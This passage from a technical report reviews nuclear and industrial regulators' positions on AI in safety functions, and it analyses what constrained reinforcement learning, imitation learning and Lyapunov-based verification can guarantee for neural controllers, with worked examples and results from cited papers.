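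AI can also do harm without performing a safety function. In the regulators' example, a program that advises on turbine maintenance recommends too little, so the turbine trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor's protection system to act. Similarly, if the trained controller on the boiler in the earlier calculation causes a dangerous pressure rise once a year instead of once in 10 years, the vessel bursts once in 10,000 years on average, ten times more often than the owner accepts.

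Designers also cannot assume that an operator will catch the error. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect some operators to distrust an AI system and others to trust it so completely that they stop checking it. The regulators ask designers to plan how a person will notice the need to intervene, how control passes from machine to person, and when it may pass back.

### Britain's route map and sandbox

The British nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) from the safety consultancy Adelard. The report proposes next steps, but it is research and does not bind anyone. It rates risk by the system's autonomy, the importance of the safety function, and whether conventional monitors or an operator would notice a failure. Autonomy ranges from systems that only inform or advise, through limited control, to full autonomy. An undetectable failure with a significant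 effect on safety functions gets the highest rating.

Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of this rating because it may be hard to determine for AI. It proposes starting with the easier uses and moving on as experience grows.

| Category | Example | What the safety argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting when a part needs maintenance | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
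| Some safety risk, and other equipment can contain it | Limited control within hard limits, or a trip function with a conventional backup | Monitors and limits that deal with the failures |
| Some safety risk, and other equipment cannot easily contain it | An autonomous system whose outputs a simpler model can veto | Mild consequences, for example because a safe state exists |
| Safety-critical, with restrictions | AI under effective human supervision | The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable |

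A plant's design can reduce the evidence that a network needs, for example by giving its trip function a backup. Suppose a trained network trips the reactor early and a conventional system trips it at a fixed limit. If the conventional system fails in one emergency in 10,000 and the network in one in 10, both fail together in one in 100,000, provided that their failures are independent. They are not independent if both systems read the same sensor. About 30 realistic emergencies without a miss would support the network's one-in-10 failure rate. False alarms also matter, because each one shuts down the plant.

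Adelard advises ONR to develop its methods for systems up to limited control before it turns to full autonomy, and warns that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical applications. The plan has three overlapping phases, lasting one to two, one to five and three to ten years. The first AI components for low-integrity uses would come in the second phase, and AI in control rooms in the third. Adelard judges that the industry is still early in the first phase. It also warns that, in the safety-critical category, restrictions strict enough to make the AI acceptable may remove its advantage over conventional equipment.

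ONR has tried out part of this in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers one network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds and another that sorts radioactive waste. Neither controls a machine or learns in use. The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposals would conflict with existing rules, but whether either system would be safe enough depends on its detailed design. The findings are not a formal regulatory position.

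The participants built a mock safety case on the claims that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will go on meeting them. The third claim is unusual for equipment with no moving parts, but a network needs it because a new type of camera or a gradual change in the material can make earlier test results irrelevant. ONR does not want a complete new assessment after every change, but it wants a method for deciding which changes need one. The same three claims would suit a controller. In the example plant, the requirement is |x| ≤ 0.8, the Lyapunov argument shows that u = −3x meets it, and regular checks of the actuator and the update interval show that it still does.

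Alongside the sandbox, ONR summarised research it had commissioned. Researchers had not yet found suitable ways to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But ONR sees signs that a suitable overall design could make AI systems demonstrably safe enough in some applications.

### American rules and an international exercise

In October 2024, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an assessment of how its existing rules apply to AI. They reviewed the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded that the framework was generally sufficient, though some areas needed clarification. The agency's current web page describes the same work but uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

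The Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the analysis, found possible gaps in 71 guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Many of the guides assume that a person carries out a test or takes an action. The institute expects full testing of an AI safety system before operation, including tests of software malfunction and fail-safe design. It also wants such systems to recognise inputs very different from the training data, detect abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading.

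The assessment is not binding, unlike the NRC's regulations. Most of these regulations state what must happen without specifying whether a person or a program does it, so they contain no general ban on learned components. But the rules for modelling emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal require physics-based models. *GURU* interprets the assessment more broadly, to mean that the NRC expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles generally.

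*GURU* (2026) proposes a control system for small transportable reactors that have no crew on site and may lose contact with their remote supervisor. According to the paper, the NRC's proposed licensing framework of May 2026 for very small reactors explicitly anticipates autonomous operation. In the *GURU* design, AI would run the reactor for long periods. If an action would violate a hard limit, or the reactor leaves its safe range, the system hands control to a conventional physics-based fallback and alerts the supervisor.

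Regulators and companies from several countries reached a similar position in RegLab, an exercise that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised. The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes the first round, in which participants discussed a hypothetical system that detects abnormal readings in real time but does not control the plant. They concluded that making an AI's reasoning understandable is necessary but not sufficient where safety is at stake. They also wanted representative, well-documented data and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

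Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that RegLab participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for AI that would justify running a plant closer to its limits. They also suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model, and setting tight boundaries to keep the system from operating in conditions absent from its training. Regulators from six countries and a Korean research institute supported the project, but its findings are recommendations and do not commit any regulator to approving anything.

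### Which loop, and who can change it

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether AI can be in the loop at a nuclear plant, and in which loop. The answer affects how much evidence an applicant needs. In a boiler, for example, the pressure controller runs continuously, and the protection system has to respond to its mistakes. The burner shutdown is in a separate loop, and if it fails, an emergency goes unanswered. A neural network that only controls pressure can rely on the shutdown. If the same network also decides when to shut down, an error that raises the pressure may also keep it from detecting that a shutdown is needed.

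The two loops can lose their separation after the plant opens, for example when somebody connects a computer that can change the settings of both. In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is for owners and operators of all critical infrastructure, not only nuclear plants.

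CISA and its partners give two examples of significant risks: models of a process may drift away from the real process over time, and AI may lead to safety procedures being bypassed. Drift can happen in a boiler when scale builds up inside the tubes and slows heat transfer, making the model inaccurate for a controller trained on clean tubes. The guidance creates no new legal duty. For a safety function, operators still have to follow the functional safety standards and any rules for their industry.

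### Do the rules lag behind the technology?

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes nuclear control as "frozen in a 1970s paradigm" of PID loops that engineers tune separately for each plant. It criticizes structural barriers to letting learning systems act on a reactor, and argues that a controller able to transfer between designs would help new small reactors. The paper accepts that controllers need verification, validation and a measure of their uncertainty. It concedes that current generative models fail to meet that standard, and does not ask for the standard to be lowered.

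The delay is easiest to see in robotics, where the revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years and still did not cover a kind of robot that companies were already using. Slow rules can reduce safety as well as progress, because until a standard covers a robot, a careful manufacturer has to devise its own tests while less careful competitors can sell without comparable testing.

Nuclear regulators say they are going slowly because their industry has little experience with AI in safety applications and standards are lacking. In 2024, CNSC, ONR and NRC did not expect standards for AI in nuclear plants to be ready soon. But governments are pressing for speed. In March 2026, the British government accepted all 47 recommendations of a review of nuclear regulation, including one for a programme to increase the use of digital technology, including AI.

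ONR argues that the British system, which sets goals and leaves the method to the operator, can accept new technology sooner than one with detailed rules, because detailed rules take time to mature. The American assessment found that most NRC rules also leave the method open, which weakens the contrast somewhat. In both countries the main obstacle to a learned safety function is the shortage of accepted evidence, and rewriting the rules would not supply that evidence. For balancing robots, however, the missing standard is itself a large part of the problem.

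### The demands they share

These documents come from different industries but call for many of the same things. A designer should put the learned part where a simpler part can limit it or take over, and be able to show that the simpler part does not share the learned part's weaknesses. The Machinery Regulation sets limits that learning may not change, and the nuclear documents call for conventional limits, monitors and backups.

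The maker also has to state the conditions for which it trained and tested the controller. The maker of a boiler controller, for example, might list the ranges of steam demand, feedwater temperature and tube condition, and the data that cover each range. During operation, a person or an automatic monitor must detect when the plant leaves the stated conditions.

The next requirement is control of changes. Anyone who retrains the network, replaces a sensor or lets the controller keep learning must first decide which earlier evidence remains valid. Some documents also call for records of decisions so that engineers can investigate a failure.

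If the safety argument relies on an operator, the designer has to show that the operator would notice the failure and have time to act. A person may have minutes to respond to a slow rise in boiler pressure, but not to a falling robot. A humanoid with its mass centred 0.8 metres above the ground doubles its lean every 0.2 seconds, by the formula for a balancing stick.

A boiler maker can use a trained controller and still meet these requirements by adding fixed limits on the valves and burner and a separate shutdown that meets SIL 2. A humanoid robot has no equally simple fallback, because whatever takes over from the network must also keep the robot balanced.

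## What training by reward, constraint or imitation guarantees

Training alone usually can't supply the evidence of safety described in the last section. The training objective can subtract reward for safety violations, put a limit on them, or have the network copy a teacher that never commits any. Each method gives a definite guarantee if the algorithm finds the best controller that the objective allows, but nobody can normally confirm that it has done so for a neural network. Even when it has, the guarantee is usually weaker than what a safety function needs.

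### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the plant crosses a limit. Suppose that running a boiler hotter adds 1 per hour to the reward and causes a violation with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour. With a penalty of 1,000 per violation, the expected penalty is only 0.1 per hour, so the best policy is to run hot. Running cooler becomes the best policy only if the penalty exceeds 10,000, or 100,000 if the probability is 10⁻⁵. The designer therefore has to know the probability of a violation before choosing the penalty.

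An enormous penalty doesn't solve this. At a violation rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, there is a 90 per cent chance of no violation in 1,000 simulated hours, so the training data would probably show only the extra output. Where violations are common, a large penalty can make it best to do nothing. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot's violations were massive, and with a coefficient of 5 it kept them low but never learned to earn any reward.

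### A limit on the average

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and safety apart. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, apart from chance. The constrained version adds a cost C and a limit d:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(t)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(t)] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the controller, and R is the reward. E is the average over random starts, disturbances and actions. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. The designer now specifies how much violation is tolerable, and the algorithm works out how heavily to penalize it.

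The limit applies to an average, and the limits people choose are loose by functional safety standards. A budget of 0.01 violations per 8-hour shift is 1.25 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 12,500 times the SIL 3 ceiling of 10⁻⁷. A budget that matched the ceiling would be 8 × 10⁻⁷ per shift, and training could not establish whether a policy met it. By the rule of three (three divided by the test time), 1,000 simulated shifts without a violation only rule out rates above about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

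Discounting loosens the budget further. With γ = 0.99 and a step of 0.1 seconds, the sum mostly reflects the first few tens of seconds. If C is 1 for every step spent outside the limits, a discounted budget of 0.01 permits one such step in 10,000, or one every 17 minutes.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, was an early way to train neural networks under such a constraint. At each step, the algorithm uses runs of the current policy to estimate how changing the weights would affect average reward and average cost. It then makes the change with the largest estimated gain in reward among those that keep the estimated cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. If no such change exists, it takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

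The estimate is good only for small changes, and Achiam and colleagues proved how wrong it can be:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the average difference between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing an action with the new policy instead of the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400ε. Even an ε of 0.001 would allow the average cost to exceed the limit by 1.4, which is 140 times the budget of 0.01. The practical algorithm also only approximates the exact step, so Achiam and colleagues added a safety factor to the cost, based on a learned prediction of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

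In the simulations, networks controlled a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit throughout training. An older method, which raises the penalty coefficient whenever the cost is too high, mostly met the limit by the end of training but not consistently before then. When the four-legged robot learned to run, its violations rose sharply before the coefficient had increased enough to curb them.

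In the simpler tasks, CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit and held it there. An optimiser should do this when violations earn reward, but engineers usually keep well away from limits.

### Average, probability or every state

An average doesn't show how violations are distributed. If 1,000 runs contain ten violating steps, the average is 0.01 per run whether ten runs had one each or a single run had all ten. The violating runs may all start from the same few states.

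| Constraint | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The expected total cost is at most d | Frequent violations from some starts, if other starts make up for them |
| Probabilistic | The chance of any violation in a run is at most p | A violation of any severity in a fraction p of runs |
| Every-state | The limit holds at every step, from every start where that is possible | No violation within the model |

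With a suitable choice of cost, a limit on the average total cost also limits the probability that a run has any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and aerial robots, assigns a cost of 1 − p/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −p/(T + 1) to each safe one, where a run has T + 1 steps. Without discounting, a run's total cost is N − p, where N is the number of unsafe steps. If the average total is at most zero, the average of N is at most p. Every run with a violation has an N of at least 1, so the probability of a violation is also at most p.

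A controller can meet the probability requirement and still fail the constraint. One that breaks the limit in one run in 1,000, for 50 steps each time, satisfies p = 0.01, but its average N of 0.05 is too high for the constraint. Discounting requires a further correction that shrinks the allowance p/(T + 1). With γ = 0.99, the correction cuts the allowance by about 40 per cent for runs of about 100 steps. For an 8-hour shift at ten steps per second, it leaves a number with more than 1,200 zeros after the decimal point. The method therefore suits short tasks, or discount factors extremely close to 1.

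When safety engineers write |x| ≤ 0.8, they usually mean that x must stay within the limit in every state. According to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), if the constraint applies only on average, even the best solution can contain individual runs that break the limit, so the paper requires the limit to hold at every step.

A training algorithm then needs a number that shows whether a state is still recoverable. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s(t)), where h is positive when the limit is broken. V(s) is the highest value h reaches from state s onward under the policy that keeps this value lowest. The state is recoverable if V(s) is zero or less.

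That definition leaves out the disturbance. In the example plant with a limit of 0.95, x = 0.92 would therefore count as recoverable under V, although the recoverable set ends at 0.9 when the disturbance is included.

Checking every state is impossible for a plant with continuous variables, so an algorithm can train only on the states it samples. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the requirement consists of infinitely many conditions, one for each state at each moment. A function like V combines all the moments into one condition per state, which still leaves infinitely many conditions, whereas a CMDP has only one.

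*SB-TRPO* (2025) aims for zero violations, because allowing any is the wrong goal when one violation is a catastrophe. Its proof that training reaches zero violations applies to an idealised update in a model with finitely many states and actions. The proof doesn't cover a robot whose state, such as how far it leans, varies continuously.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost at each step, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another. It permits violations during learning but bounds their total, assuming that some safe policy exists from the starting state. The bound grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. If it grew with the square root, 100 times as many episodes would make it ten times as large. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot learning beside people.

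Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, train a network to estimate each state's risk, a number between 0 and 1 that is exactly 0 if the current policy never breaks a limit from that state. Often a change of weights that raises the reward also raises the risk. Their method then takes the change that would raise the reward and the change that would lower the risk, removes from each the part that opposes the other, and combines what is left. They prove that every such update increases the reward and lowers the risk, provided that the gradients are exact, the objectives are smooth and the steps are small. Real training doesn't meet the first condition, because it estimates gradients from samples. The theorem also covers only the average risk over starting states, and it brings that average close to the lowest achievable value,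 which may not be zero.

They compared the method with CPO on four simulated tasks in which a vehicle or robot travels to a goal. The table gives averages over the last tenth of training, for five random seeds.

| Task | Episodes with a violation, CPO | Episodes with a violation, Hao and colleagues | Reward, CPO | Reward, Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 50.2% | 4.9% | 22.4 | 23.7 |
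| Car | 46.9% | 0.5% | 12.7 | 28.6 |
| Four-legged robot | 4.8% | 0.3% | 25.7 | 25.1 |
| Racing car | 26.1% | 4.5% | 17.7 | 13.9 |

The comparison slightly favours the new method, because CPO's constraint applies only on average and CPO may have met it despite some violations. But the improvement is large, and the reward was clearly lower only on the racing car. An older method in the same comparison, which also constrains every state, broke the limits in 84 per cent of racing-car episodes, so the type of constraint alone doesn't determine the result.

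Even the best figure, 0.3 per cent, is far too high for a safety function. If each episode lasted an 8-hour shift, that would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴ violations per hour, several thousand times the SIL 3 ceiling.

### Copying a teacher

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. If training succeeds, the network's actions are close to the teacher's on average, in states like those in the data. This does not guarantee that the network will stay within limits, even if the teacher is a controller that never breaks them.

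In the worked plant, an error that never exceeds 0.05 would be harmless, because the loop near zero would at worst obey dx/dt = −2x + 0.05 and settle within 0.025 of zero. But training controls the average error, not the maximum. Suppose a network copies u = −3x perfectly except between x = 0.50 and 0.51, where it commands +1 when the teacher would command −1. Its average error over all states between −1 and 1 is 0.01. Yet a state that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.51 and stops there, because the network pushes it back up if it drops lower. On the positive side, the region of attraction now ends at 0.5 instead of 1.

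A copy also makes mistakes that lead it to states the teacher never visited. A common remedy, DAgger, runs the copy, asks the teacher what it would have done in the states the copy reached, and adds those answers to the training data. The training data then covers more states, but still only those that some run has reached.

### A copied controller for a reactor

*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) tested imitation on a simulated pressurised water reactor that adjusts its power to meet changing grid demand. The controller either adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water or dilutes the boron already there. To satisfy the safety constraint, it must keep the axial offset within 5 percentage points of a reference value. The axial offset is the difference in power between the upper and lower halves of the core, as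 a share of total power.

The teacher was a model predictive controller that plans 30 minutes ahead. The team recorded about 80,000 of its decisions from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each, then added 100 runs with DAgger. It trained four networks. Two of them separately process slow variables such as xenon, fast variables such as the power distribution, and the expected demand, then combine the results.

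Over 1,000 new runs of 48 hours, the teacher never broke a constraint. The networks stayed within the limits in 92.2 to 97.8 per cent of runs. Even the best network failed in 22 runs, an average of at least one violation per 2,200 simulated hours. In one example, grid demand had been rising but suddenly fell 15 hours into the run, and the axial offset went below −5 per cent.

Copying the teacher more accurately did not always make the network safer. Adding a training term meant to make the network's internal variables less redundant reduced the average gap to the teacher's actions from 0.78 to 0.68 per cent, but it also reduced the share of safe runs from 97.8 to 95.3 per cent. Beja-Battais and colleagues conclude that imitation error is a poor predictor of whether a controller will stay within its limits.

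Results were better when the network only supplied a first guess to the teacher's optimiser, which then worked out the action. In this role, three of the four networks had no unsafe runs and the largest had four, while computing time fell by about 15 per cent. The safety came from the optimiser, which belongs with the methods that correct a controller's actions at run time.

Beja-Battais and colleagues state that their test was not strictly out of distribution. The test runs were new, but they came from the same random generator as the training runs. The 97.8 per cent figure therefore applies to demand patterns like those in training, on a simulator of one plant. Worn pumps or faulty sensors could lower the figure.

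### A language model that moves control rods

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* reports an experiment in which a small language model with 360 million parameters produced commands for control rods. Given the starting power and a target as a string of numbers, the model wrote another string giving the position, start time and speed for each of two groups of rods, called banks. A simulator carried out the command and returned the final power.

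The researchers trained the model first on valid rod commands alone, then on commands paired with the power changes they produce. They tested each version on 2,000 cases. Without the first stage, the model succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

| Training examples | Final power within 5% of target | Final power within 1% of target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
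| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

A simpler rule, with six gains for different sizes and directions of change, reached 75.8 per cent within 5 per cent. The paper acknowledges that this rule was not a strong baseline, and a comparison with model predictive control has not yet been done.

The best model missed by more than 5 per cent in 53 runs, almost all of them when it moved both banks at once. Moving both banks worked in 23 of 75 attempts. None of the 2,000 cases had an error above 10 per cent. By the rule for tests on demand, this supports a probability below about 1 in 670 of an error that large, for cases drawn in the same way. The paper also gives a worst-case error of under 2 per cent, which cannot be right given the 53 misses.

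The test measured only the final power, so a run could count as a success even if the power overshot on the way. The 97.4 per cent therefore describes accuracy, not how often the reactor stayed within its limits. The model sent one command per run and received no measurements until the run was over, so it could not have responded to a disturbance. The paper uses "closed loop" to mean that a simulator carried out the command, but a control engineer would call this an open loop, which has no region of attraction to measure.

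Changing the starting position of the rods exposed another weakness. The researchers trained a variant on two starting positions, one the mirror image of the other. It came within 5 per cent of the target in 99.6 per cent of cases from the usual position and 90.3 per cent from the mirrored one, where the largest error was 21.2 per cent. They attribute the gap to the simulated core, in which one bank has six rod assemblies and the other four, so the same movement has a stronger effect from the mirrored position. These results do not show how the variant would perform from a position it was not trained on.

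The paper does not treat these results as proof of safety in a real plant. It proposes the model as one component of a larger system with fault handling and a fallback.

### Why good scores say little about the region of attraction

A return or a violation rate is an average over the runs that somebody chose to make, while the region of attraction also includes starting states that nobody tried. Suppose every run of the worked plant, in training and testing, starts within 0.3 of zero. One network has learned u = −3x, clipped as usual. Another gives the same output up to |x| = 0.35 but zero beyond that, where it had no data. Both keep the state within 0.3 of zero under any permitted disturbance, so their runs are identical, with the same return and no violations. Without disturbance, the first has a region of attraction out to 1 and the second only out to 0.35. If a shove moves the state to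 0.4, it passes 0.8 after 0.7 seconds under the second network.

Hao and colleagues tested something close to this on a simulated car braking for an obstacle, a problem simple enough to calculate the distances and speeds from which the car can still stop. They ran each trained controller from the same 15 starting states. Their own controller always stopped in time, and its cost function averaged 1 per cent above the optimum. CPO also stopped every time, but its cost function was 39 per cent above the optimum. The other three methods each hit the obstacle from at least one starting state. The learned estimate of the safe region mostly matched the calculated boundary, but it was less accurate in areas that training had rarely visited. The same check can't be made for a walking robot, because nobody has a calculated boundary for one.

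The highest possible return doesn't guarantee stability either. Suppose the worked plant has no actuator limit and earns a reward of −x² − 10u² at each moment, discounted by a factor e^(−ρt). The best gain is then

K = 1 − ρ/2 + √((1 − ρ/2)² + 1/10)

and stability requires a K above 1. With ρ = 2 per second, the best gain is 0.32, so the optimal controller lets the state grow. Holding the state back costs effort now, and the discount makes the later deviations seem cheap. At the more usual γ = 0.99 per step of 0.1 seconds, ρ is about 0.1, the best gain is 1.95 and the loop is stable.

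## Proving that a neural controller is stable

A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity V that falls along every trajectory. It proves stability for every starting state in a region, including those that no test run has visited. For u = −3x it was easy to guess V = x². For a neural controller nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so researchers train a second network to act as V and then have a program check the two together. A successful check proves stability only for the model of the plant. The computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables, which limits the machines the method can cover.

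### Training the two networks together

The designer needs a model of the plant, a controller network and a network for the Lyapunov function V. At each sampled state, the training program computes dV/dt under the current controller and applies the loss max(0, dV/dt + δ), which penalises the state unless V falls at a rate of at least a small margin δ. Gradient descent adjusts both networks, so it can remove a violation by changing either the controller's action or the shape of V.

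Training both networks together from random weights often fails, because a random controller may let the plant diverge, and then no valid V exists. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) instead first trains the controller to copy a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear controller for a model of the plant simplified around its operating point. It then trains V for that controller, and finally trains both networks jointly.

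A loss of zero means only that the Lyapunov conditions hold at the sampled states, so a program next searches the region for counterexamples, which are states where V fails to fall. It starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction in which dV/dt rises fastest, keeping it inside the region. The designer adds any counterexamples to the training data, retrains and searches again. When the search finds none, a verifier checks the whole region, and the designer adds any violations it finds to the data too. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

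The search takes little compute but can miss defects. The flawed copy of u = −3x from the last section, for example, commands +1 between x = 0.50 and 0.51. This strip doesn't affect the slope of dV/dt outside it, so the search finds it only if a starting point lands inside. With one state variable, 1,000 random starts between −1 and 1 hit the strip with a probability above 99 per cent. With twelve variables, a defect that takes up a tenth of the range of each one fills a trillionth of the region, and a million random starts would almost certainly miss it.

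CEGIS also needs a good starting point, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, obtain from a separate first stage. It uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about a function W that lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(∫₀^∞ x(t)² dt)

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x. In the worked plant without disturbance, W is 0.08 at x = 0.5, 0.46 at 0.8, 0.77 at 0.9 and 0.996 at 0.99, and it approaches 1 as x approaches 1. V = x² has no such feature at the edge. A network trained to resemble W therefore gives a running estimate of where the region ends, and the program takes one batch of samples inside that estimate and another where W is close to 1.

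Random sampling can't do this in higher dimensions. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training box. The box also grows during training, because the program simulates trajectories and widens the box to include the farthest states from which they still return. The cart-pole's box started at ±0.4 in each variable and ended between ±3.6 and ±13.2.

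Li and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. They tested on the cart-pole and on a drone that moves in a vertical plane. With random sampling, or with CEGIS alone, no run passed any check. With the first stage alone, every sampled trajectory returned to the operating point, but the counterexample search still found states where V rose. Only runs that used both stages passed that search.

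### The box and the level set

The condition that the verifier has to prove involves two regions, a box B, which is a range for each state variable, and a level set of V. For a loop that acts in steps, x(k+1) = g(x(k)), the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues states it roughly as follows. For every x in B,

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

If V is zero at the operating point and positive elsewhere, then all states in B with V below ρ belong to the region of attraction.

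The proof uses a box because the verifier computes with ranges of variables. It also uses a level set of the Lyapunov function V, because a state can leave the box while V is falling.

Requiring V to fall throughout the box is usually too strict. If the box for the example plant is |x| ≤ 1.2, the requirement fails at x = 1.1, where x still grows at a rate of 0.1 with the actuator at full strength, even though the controller works whenever |x| < 1. With V = x² and ρ = 0.98, the option V(x) ≥ ρ exempts every state with |x| above about 0.99, and the check succeeds.

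The requirement that g(x) stays in B matters when the level set extends outside the box. If the box allows a pendulum to lean up to 30 degrees, a pendulum at 29 degrees that is still swinging outwards can lose energy yet pass 30 degrees, into a region the verifier has not checked. In continuous time, the verifier instead shows that the state's velocity points inwards wherever the box's boundary lies inside the level set.

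### Branch and bound by hand

With V = x², the rate of change is dV/dt = 2x(x + u), so for positive x the verifier has to show that x + u is negative. Interval arithmetic computes the range of u = −3x (clipped at −1) from the range of x, then adds the upper ends of the two ranges to get an upper bound on x + u.

| Interval for x | Range of u | Upper bound on x + u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −1 to −0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Proved |
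| 0.1 to 0.4 | −1 to −0.3 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | Inconclusive |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.6 to −0.3 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | Proved |
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | Inconclusive |

One subtraction proves the condition for every state between 0.2 and 0.4. The condition also holds on the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, where x + u never exceeds −0.2, but the method cannot prove it there because the arithmetic pairs the largest x with the action for the smallest x. Splitting the interval at 0.2 gives two pieces, and the method proves the condition on both. Branch and bound repeats this process, computing bounds, discarding the pieces it has proved and splitting the rest.

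For an interval from a to b that starts below 1/3, the upper bound is b − 3a, so the proof works whenever b is less than 3a. Seven intervals, each at most twice as long as the one before, cover everything from 0.01 to 0.99. Extending the range ten times closer to zero takes three or four more intervals. An interval that starts at 0 has the upper bound b, which is always positive, so no amount of splitting can prove the interval that starts at 0.

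Tighter bounds reduce the need to split intervals. Between 0.1 and 0.4, the clipped rule lies on or below the straight line −0.067 − 2.33x, which joins its values at the two ends. Adding x to the line before taking the maximum gives x + u ≤ −0.067 − 1.33x, which is at most −0.2. This proves that x + u is negative on the whole interval without splitting it, and −0.2 is the exact maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. It bounds each operation in the network by straight lines and carries these bounds back from the output to the state, so it accounts for x appearing twice. But on the interval from 0 to 0.4, linear bounds give only x + u ≤ −1.5x, which reaches zero at x = 0.

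### The gap around the operating point

No verifier can prove that x + u is negative at x = 0, because it is zero there. Close to zero, V decreases so little that any slack in the bounds hides the decrease. A trained V may also have its minimum slightly off the operating point. Practical proofs therefore leave out a small level set V ≤ c₁ and show that V decreases wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger value c₂. In the two-stage study, Li and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, the sets V ≤ c₁ and V ≤ c₂ are then both invariant, and every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time.

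A check that leaves out a neighbourhood of the operating point doesn't prove that the state reaches that point. If training had produced u = −3x + 0.01, the loop near zero would follow dx/dt = −2x + 0.01 and come to rest at 0.005. A check that leaves out |x| < 0.01 would still succeed, although x = 0 would not be an equilibrium. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that leaving out a neighbourhood can give practical stability, meaning that the state ends up near the operating point and stays there, but not asymptotic stability.

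Li and colleagues tested published controllers from an earlier method and found that all of them had such an offset, commanding the wrong action at the operating point. One applied a force of 0.37 instead of zero to a mass that should sit still. Their own controller subtracts the network's output at the operating point, so its error there is zero for any weights.

For a hazard limit of 0.8, a gap of 0.01 makes little difference, though a motor might oscillate inside it for years. In continuous time, a state leaving the gap enters the surrounding band, where V falls, and turns back. A digital controller moves the state in jumps, which can carry it past the band. With an update every 0.1 seconds, the worst possible action inside the gap takes the plant in the worked example from 0.01 to 0.12, and it returns. With one update per second, the same action would take it to 1.75, from which no controller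 can bring it back. A separate check of where one step from inside the gap can lead rules this out.

The gap can also be closed by hand if the network is smooth. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses a verifier outside a small ball and a linear approximation of the loop inside it. If the loop in the worked example were dx/dt = −2x near zero, plus an error of at most 50x², V would fall for all nonzero |x| below 0.04. That covers a gap of 0.01, so the two proofs overlap. With the disturbance included, the gap doesn't need closing, since a steady push of 0.1 holds the state at 0.05 anyway.

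### Three kinds of verifier

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for a counterexample, a state in the region where V does not fall. If a solver proves that none exists, the condition holds throughout the region. Some solvers, such as Z3, handle polynomials exactly. Others, such as dReal, also accept sines and the smooth functions inside many networks. No algorithm can decide the question for these functions over an unbounded region, so dReal needs a bounded region, which it divides into ever smaller boxes, much as in the calculation by hand.

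Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The controller of the worked plant is such a network:

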